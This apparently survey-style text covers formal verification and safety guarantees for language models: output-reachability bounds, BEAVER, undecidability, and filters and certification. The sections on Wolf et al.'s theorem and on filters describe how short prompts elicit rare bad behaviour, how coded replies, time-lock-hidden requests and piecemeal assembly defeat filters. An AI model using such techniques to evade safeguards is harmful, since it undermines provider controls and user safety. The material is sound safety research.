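DeepT can also certify a classifier when an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. A 20-word sentence with four choices for each word has about a trillion versions, and one zonotope can cover them all. Bonaert and colleagues estimate that checking the versions one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. This works because synonyms tend to have similar vectors, so a fairly small zonotope contains them.

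If a controller may write any token at a position, the verifier needs a set that contains the vectors of the whole vocabulary. Suppose each entry of the queries and keys can then be anywhere from −1 to 1. With 64 entries, an attention score is a sum of 64 products divided by 8, so interval arithmetic can only place it between −8 and 8. This allows an attention weight of almost anything from 0 to 1. After one layer, the bounds establish little more than that the output is some average of the values, and the next layer's bounds are computed from these. The single-layer theorem has a similar weakness, because it also assumes the worst possible attention score.

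The verifier can instead divide the prompts into smaller groups and bound each group separately. At the extreme, every prompt is its own group, which makes the bounds exact but amounts to trying every prompt. If the verifier sorts a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens into 100 sets of 500 similar tokens, ten-token prompts still form $10^{20}$ groups, and the bound for each group must hold for any of 500 tokens at every position. A good verifier would split groups only where the bounds are too loose, but nobody appears to have done this for free prompts on a trained language model.

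Longer outputs add another kind of splitting. If the bounds leave 20 candidates for the first output token, the verifier has to follow each one separately or cover them all with one larger set. Verifying a classifier doesn't require this, because a classifier gives a single answer.

It is possible to cover every prompt by ignoring nearly the whole model. Grivas and colleagues' test for blocked tokens does this, because it examines only the last layer. Normalization lets us extend the idea to probabilities. Many models normalize the feature vector just before the last layer, which limits its length to about $\sqrt{d}$ (leaving aside a learned rescaling that a verifier could include). The lead of token $y$ over token $z$ is then at most

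$$\sqrt{d}\;\|e_y - e_z\|$$

where $e_y$ and $e_z$ are their weight vectors in the last layer. With $d = 4{,}096$ and weight vectors 0.05 apart, the lead is at most 3.2, so $y$ can be at most about 25 times as likely as $z$. No prompt could then give $y$ a probability above 96%, and at a threshold of 99% it would be unreachable. But at a distance of 1, the largest possible lead is 64, and the bound excludes nothing of practical interest.

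### Verifying the replies to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) verifies much larger models by fixing the prompt and computing a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a sampled reply passes a test. The program needs the model's next-token probabilities and an automatic test that accepts or rejects each complete reply.

The program builds a tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is a complete reply, it runs the test. If not, it runs the model once to get the probability of every next token. The lower limit is the total probability of the replies that have passed, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

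Suppose the first token is A, B or C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Replies that start with A and pass have a total probability of 50%, and those that start with A and fail have 10%, so the chance of a passing reply is between 50% and 90%. Replies that start with B add 27% that pass and 3% that fail, which moves the limits to 77% and 87%. The program can then report that this prompt has less than a 90% chance of a reply that passes, without examining any that start with C. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding the tree resolves every branch above a chosen probability in fewer model runs.

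The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a request with a system prompt written to provoke violations. A prompt counts as risky if the model's probability of failing the test is above 10%, and as safe if it is at most 10%. The table shows how many of the 300 prompts per task the program classified as risky, classified as safe or left undecided.

| Model | Insecure code | Toxic text |
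|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across all five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many prompts that risked producing toxic text as a verifier that sampled whole replies, but only 1.2 times as many that risked producing insecure code. One prompt took about two minutes, and all 300 took less than 25 minutes with 32 running in parallel. The largest model used two graphics processors, and the others used one.

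Replies could be at most 32 tokens long, or 16 in a third test about leaked email addresses, and the program treated a reply that reached the limit as complete. It therefore can't rule out a violation that starts at token 40. Longer replies also have more branches, which makes the limits harder to tighten. The results hold only for sampling at temperature 1. (Greedy decoding needs no such program for a fixed prompt, since one run gives the only possible reply.)

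A prompt labeled "safe" can still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, so violations may still be reachable. The label does guarantee that no single violating reply has a probability above 10%. Raising the required pass rate would strengthen this guarantee but leave more prompts undecided.

None of this covers a free prompt. At the parallel speed of about five seconds per prompt, testing every one-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about three days on one processor. Testing every two-token prompt would take about 400 years.

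Wadhwa and colleagues extend their analysis from single prompts to a whole collection by sampling prompts from it at random. For leaked email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for every model. The limit for each prompt is proven, but the step to the whole collection is statistical. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the method gives a minimum share of risky prompts but no maximum. The minimum is useful for showing that a model is dangerous, but to show that it is safe, an auditor would have to count the undecided prompts as risky. For insecure code, these make up 40% to 54% of the total.

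### Whether an algorithm could always decide

A perfect verifier would always decide whether some input makes a given encoder produce a chosen output, and would never answer "don't know". *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for one class of encoders, no such algorithm exists.

The proof uses tiles with rules about which may lie next to each other. An input text lists the tiles of a pattern row by row, and the encoder accepts the text only if every tile fits its neighbors and the pattern starts and ends correctly. The encoder therefore accepts at least one input exactly when a valid pattern exists. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid pattern exists, so none can decide for every encoder whether it accepts any input.

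These encoders take inputs of any length, number their positions without limit and use hard attention, which uses only the tokens with the highest score. The result still holds if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether it holds for softmax attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) cites a 2026 paper by Sälzer and others that proves undecidability for softmax attention without position numbers, when the precision is finite but has no fixed limit.

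Real models have a limited context window and a fixed number of bits, and either limit makes the question decidable:

- **Limited length.** An algorithm can try every input up to the limit. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if its size includes the length limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it includes only the number of digits needed to write the limit down. NEXPTIME problems can take exponential time even to check a proposed answer. Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness result, described earlier, also limits the prompt's length.
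- **Fixed precision.** If position information repeats after a fixed number of tokens, the encoder can't tell some very long inputs from shorter ones. Whenever any input works, one of at most exponential length works too, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position information, it is decidable but at least NEXPTIME-hard.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input works is even harder for transformers whose attention always picks exactly one token, such as the most recent one with the highest score. For these transformers, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even at fixed precision, which means that it can require an exponential amount of memory. The difference is probably because Sälzer and colleagues' fixed-precision encoders don't have the masking that lets these transformers always find the latest earlier token of a certain kind.

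The proof uses small transformers that check whether a text counts correctly up to an enormous number. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with a number $n$, but the shortest text it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For $n = 10$, that is more than $10^{308}$. No context window could hold such a text, so the output would be unreachable in a real service.

The NP result points to an asymmetry between proving that an output is reachable and proving that it isn't. A developer can prove that an output is reachable by presenting a prompt that produces it, which anyone can check by running the model. An auditor has no comparable evidence that no prompt of up to $n$ tokens produces the output. Unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some true claims of unreachability have no short proof.

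These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that verification is hard for any particular trained model. The proofs use weights chosen to make the transformer check tilings or count, and training on text may produce nothing similar. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such large counters, because these may be easier to verify. Verification is already NP-hard for simple networks without attention, but researchers have made substantial practical progress on those and compare their tools in a yearly competition.

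The theorems also do not rule out verifiers that sometimes return "don't know", as Sälzer and colleagues point out. An outer bound can prove one output unreachable in one model even if no algorithm could handle every model. Current verifiers fail on free prompts mainly because their bounds are too loose. Tighter relaxations, or models trained to be easy to bound, could improve that.

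## Whether wide reachability rules out safety guarantees

Current verifiers can't prove that a trained language model will behave safely on every prompt. Some researchers argue that no such guarantee can ever come from the model itself, because a suitable prompt can bring back any behavior that training has made rare but not eliminated. Others reply that a provider also controls how the system picks tokens and which replies it sends, and that a guarantee can come from those controls.

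### How a prompt can bring back a rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behavior, such as politeness. They write the distribution of texts that a model produces without a prompt as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved one. The two might correspond to abusive and polite texts in the training data. A prompt $s$ changes their weights to $w_-$ and $w_+$ by Bayes' rule:

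$$\frac{w_-}{w_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more likely under the ill-behaved component than under the other therefore shifts the weight towards the ill-behaved component. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and each sentence of the prompt is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the other. Each sentence then provides 0.5 nats of evidence, where nats are the units used with natural logarithms.

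| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 23 | 91% |
| 30 | 99.7% |

Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes about 23 sentences. Making the behavior much rarer adds little to the length, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were one in a trillion, 60 sentences would be enough.

The theorem has two conditions. The average score of the ill-behaved component must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt, and each further sentence that the component writes must carry at least $\beta$ nats of evidence on average. Then, for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

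$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

With the same numbers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives 26 sentences. Replacing $\ln 4$ with $\ln 2$ would lower this to 25, and the smaller constant is enough because the well-behaved component can raise the average score by at most $2w_+$, and $w_+$ is below $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$ after $n$ sentences.

The illustration probably understates the danger. For behaviors such as disagreeableness in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\beta$ lies between 5 and 20 and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30. With these values, the formula gives a prompt length of about one to seven sentences.

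Researchers also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable, used the copy to write prompts, and gave these to the original model. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed this by only about one sentence.

Two common safeguards force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't rule out the attack. If the provider adds a protective system prompt, the attacker's prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the provider generates $n$ replies and sends the best-behaved one, the attacker needs $\ln(n)/\beta$ more sentences. In the illustration, choosing the best of 100 replies adds about nine sentences.

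### What the theorem assumes

Describing a distribution as a mixture assumes very little, because we can split any distribution into a better and a worse component. The much stronger assumptions are the conditions on the ill-behaved component.

That component has to stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt contains. Suppose a model has at least a 99% chance of turning polite for good after any abusive sentence, whoever wrote it. Each further sentence makes an unbroken run of abuse at least 100 times less likely. If the model had a component of weight $\alpha$ that never stopped being abusive, the probability of such a run would stay at or above $\alpha$, however long the run. The model therefore has no such component, and the theorem doesn't apply to it, even if it often starts out abusive. Safety training could in principle produce recoveries like this, but Llama 2 did not recover in the experiment.

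The evidence also has to keep accumulating. Wolf and colleagues note that they can relax this condition to allow evidence that fades slowly, as a power of the prompt's length. But if each sentence carried half as much evidence as the one before, starting at 0.5 nats, the total would average at most 1 nat, which would raise a weight of 0.0001 only to about 0.00027.

Nobody knows how to extract a trained model's components, so the experiments used fine-tuned copies as stand-ins. The results are good evidence that a short prompt can change the attitude of one chat model from 2023. They are weaker evidence about behavior that requires knowledge or skill, because the theorem concerns the average score of the next sentence, and a hostile reply can get a very low score without containing any correct information.

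The theorem is still a strong reason not to infer safety from a low rate of bad replies. A model that misbehaves in one of 10,000 ordinary conversations may misbehave in most conversations that begin with the right 26 sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but a limit of a few sentences would make most services useless.

### Filters that judge meaning

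A provider can also filter the model's inputs or outputs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably determine what a text means.

Glukhov and colleagues base one argument on Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior belongs to a given class, unless the class contains all behaviors or none. A filter that has to block harmful code, however it is written, would have to make this kind of decision. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't analyze.

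Their second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user asks for the reply in a reversible code. To someone who knows the code, the coded reply means the same as the original, so a filter based on meaning should treat the two alike. But for any harmless-looking string, some code turns a forbidden text into that string. A filter that checks only the reply, without information about which codes the user knows, would therefore have to allow everything or block everything.

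This proof requires a model that can apply any reversible code on request. Glukhov and colleagues concede that existing models may not be able to, although a model with access to a code interpreter might. The proof also treats a string as forbidden if the user might know a matching code, however unlikely that is. In practice, people who deploy filters accept some risk. The proof also doesn't apply to filters that receive the prompt as well as the output, as many do.

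A user could also collect harmless parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. No filter that examines one reply at a time can detect this, even if it judges every reply correctly. But the user must know how the parts fit together, and someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already have the text.

### Filters with limited computing time

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that perfect filters may exist but examine whether an efficient one does. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the version they use, the solution is the remainder left when $n$ divides

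$$r^{2^t}$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. The assumption is that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times in a row, and that extra processors don't help.

The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For $n = 11 \times 13 = 143$, the powers of $r$ repeat every 120 steps (provided neither prime divides $r$), so a million squarings give the same result as raising $r$ to a power below 120. That takes at most six squarings and a few multiplications.

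In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs for much less time can't tell the prompt from harmless ones. The table lists the assumptions behind this result and three related ones.

| Filter that fails | Cryptographic assumption | Other condition |
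|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The model looks for hidden puzzles and solves them |
| Any efficient prompt filter | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
| Any efficient prompt filter | Public-key encryption exists | The attacker knows the model's public key |
| Any efficient output filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Nobody can recognize the harm efficiently |

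"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

All four results show that some model defeats the filters. The researchers construct that model to find and obey hidden messages. Ball and colleagues grant that its behavior may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. This is a fair warning about models from an untrusted developer, who could have built in such a weakness, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Ball and colleagues also conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety, but their theorems only rule out a filter that works for every model, and a provider needs one that works for a particular model.

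The result on output filters is even narrower. In its proof, a reply counts as harmful because of a hidden message that no efficient program could read. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, such as when a reply must not contain a certain password.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a filter can't have all three of these properties:

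- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output strictly safe.

Suppose each prompt is a number, its harm score is the same number, and only scores below 0 are safe. The filter leaves every negative number unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0 unchanged, even though a score of 0 is not safe.

In this example, a filter that turns every positive number into 0 is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone, and its output never exceeds the limit. The failure hardly matters here, because a provider could set the limit slightly below the level of harm it wants to prevent. But Bhatt and colleagues prove that some prompts stay clearly unsafe after filtering if harm rises steeply enough in some direction compared with how far the filter can lower it.

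The proof also requires a connected space, in which one prompt can change gradually into any other. Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, so the theorem applies to them only through a continuous curve fitted between them. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a filter that makes every output safe must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. A filter that replaces every harmful request with "Please decline" does this without losing anything its provider wants to keep. Their theorems don't cover blocklists, output filters or systems that may reject a prompt.

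### Removing strings by construction

A provider can guarantee that certain strings never appear by changing the decoding rule. In constrained decoding, a program works out before each step which tokens could still lead to an allowed output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If $M$ is the set of tokens that may follow the text so far, then according to *GrammarRL* (2026) the new probability of a token $y$ in $M$ is

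$$P_M(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{v \in M} P(v)}$$

In the softmax example from the first section, the tokens a, b and c had probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%. If the program forbids b, the probability of a rises to 27% and that of c to 73%. A prompt can change these two probabilities, but no prompt can make b reachable at any temperature, because the program removes b after the model has computed its probabilities.

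The program has to look ahead. If the only allowed outputs are "a c" and "b b", it must forbid c as the first token and, after an a, every token except c. *ChopChop* (2025) defines such a program as sound if every output it returns is allowed, and complete if it can return every allowed output with positive probability. A safety guarantee requires only soundness, but a program that never returns anything is sound, so a useful program must also be complete or close to it.

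Constrained decoding can also lower the quality of the output, because it chooses each token without accounting for how likely the allowed continuations are. Suppose a model starts with *a* 90% of the time and with *b* 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after *a* are allowed, while all of its continuations after *b* are. Among the allowed outputs the model would write on its own, 92% start with *b*. Constrained decoding still picks *a* 90% of the time and then forces a continuation that has at most a 1% probability under the model.

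For some restricted programming languages, the allowed set can even depend on what a program does when it runs. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method for producing scripts that are certain to finish and run without errors. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the method only has to produce programs it can show to be correct and may leave out other correct ones.

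An exact check of the finished reply gives the same kind of guarantee. If a program withholds every reply that contains a listed string, the system can't send that string, although the model can still produce it. A user may still get a paraphrase or a coded version, so a list of exact strings is a poor way to block a meaning. Allowing only replies from a fixed list can block meanings too, if someone reads every reply on the list in advance, but then the system can't say anything new.

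### Bounding a reply's probability over all prompts

Domain certification limits the probability of each off-topic reply rather than setting a fixed list of outputs. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) combines a general language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ trained only on texts about the permitted topic. The guide does not receive the user's prompt.

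The general model proposes a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. The system accepts the reply if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$$

where $k$ is a setting that the provider chooses. If the reply fails the test, the system tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer.

On each attempt, $L$ proposes $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and the system accepts $y$ only if this is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability that the system sends $y$ is therefore at most

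$$2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for all prompts, including unreadable ones found by search. The table shows two 20-token replies, with $k = 5$ and one attempt.

| | On topic | Off topic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token under L | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability per token under G | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Ratio per token (limit: 32) | 10 | 500 |
| Result | accepted | rejected |
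| Highest probability under any prompt | no limit below 1 | about $10^{-30}$ |

The protection is much weaker for short replies. With the same values, the limit for an off-topic reply of two tokens is only about one in 1,000.

The guarantee makes the system refuse some valid answers. Emde and colleagues tested a medical system with Llama-3-8B as the general model and a guide of 184 million parameters. To keep the probability of every off-topic reply in their test set below $10^{-5}$, the system had to refuse 15% of valid medical answers. On the medical benchmark PubMedQA, they counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and the system accepted the reference answer. Accuracy by this measure fell from 73.4% without a guarantee to 66.7% with a bound of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

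Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this guarantee, because the theorem applies only to the general model. A prompt may make $L$ write abuse every time, but the guide still gives abuse a very low probability, so the system declines to answer. A system that picks the best of $n$ replies can't decline, since it has to send one of them even if all are bad.

The limit applies to each string separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for an example service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so it would send any one forbidden string at most 0.3 times a year on average. For 1,000 forbidden strings, the combined limit is an average of 315 forbidden replies a year, and a forbidden topic has far more than 1,000 possible wordings.

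In principle, an auditor could bound the probability of all forbidden replies together. The probability of sending any forbidden reply of $N$ tokens is at most $2^{kN}\, T$ times the total probability that $G$ gives to all such replies. Since no attacker can influence $G$, the auditor could estimate this total by random sampling. But with $k = 5$ and $N = 20$, the multiplier is about $10^{30}$, so for the bound to be useful the total would have to be below $10^{-30}$, which no sample could confirm.

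The guide also evaluates each reply without its context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot whose guide accepts the reply "Once a year," which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but bad advice on how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a statement from its opposite. So the method can keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it can't ensure that the medical advice is safe.

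### Forcing a string and gaining information

The impossibility results and the safety guarantees can both hold because they concern different things. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt eliciting harmful output exists for certain models, but not how often anyone would send it. Constrained decoding and domain certification cover every prompt, but they limit the strings a model produces, while most arguments against filters concern what those strings mean. A guarantee about strings is enough if a service must never reveal a particular password, but not if it must withhold dangerous knowledge, which a user can learn from many different texts.

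The success rate of forcing strings can also make the risk from dangerous knowledge look greater than it is. For example, many of the successful prompts in Li and colleagues' experiments were requests to repeat a text that the user already had.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, separate two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants to force the model to produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question and may do so from replies that are each permitted. If $p_0$ is the probability that this attacker gives to the correct answer before the conversation and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

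$$p_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

| Case | Before | After | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has the model repeat a known answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An unlikely answer becomes very likely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| A very unlikely answer stays unlikely | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The probability rises ninefold in both of the last two cases, but the factor $p_1$ makes the leakage small in the last, where the attacker still wouldn't believe the answer.

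Copied text can still do harm if it reaches someone other than the user. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer may hurt the company, even though the user dictated the insult. If the model can send emails or run programs, a forced string may trigger an action. For these risks, the security adversary is the right threat model, and an exact check of the output can help.

A provider could limit what users learn by restricting how much information the replies carry. A system that can send only eight different replies reveals at most three bits per reply, whatever the prompt. But small amounts add up, so the provider also has to limit the number of replies. Glukhov and colleagues propose a bound on the expected leakage over a fixed number of questions. One way to meet this bound is to return an empty reply at random, with a probability that depends on how much the real reply could reveal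 in the worst case.

Any bound on information leakage provably makes the system less useful, because harmless users often need the same information as malicious ones. The leakage also depends on what the user already knew. A reply that reveals nothing to a chemist may reveal a great deal to a beginner, so a provider has to decide whose knowledge to use as the baseline.
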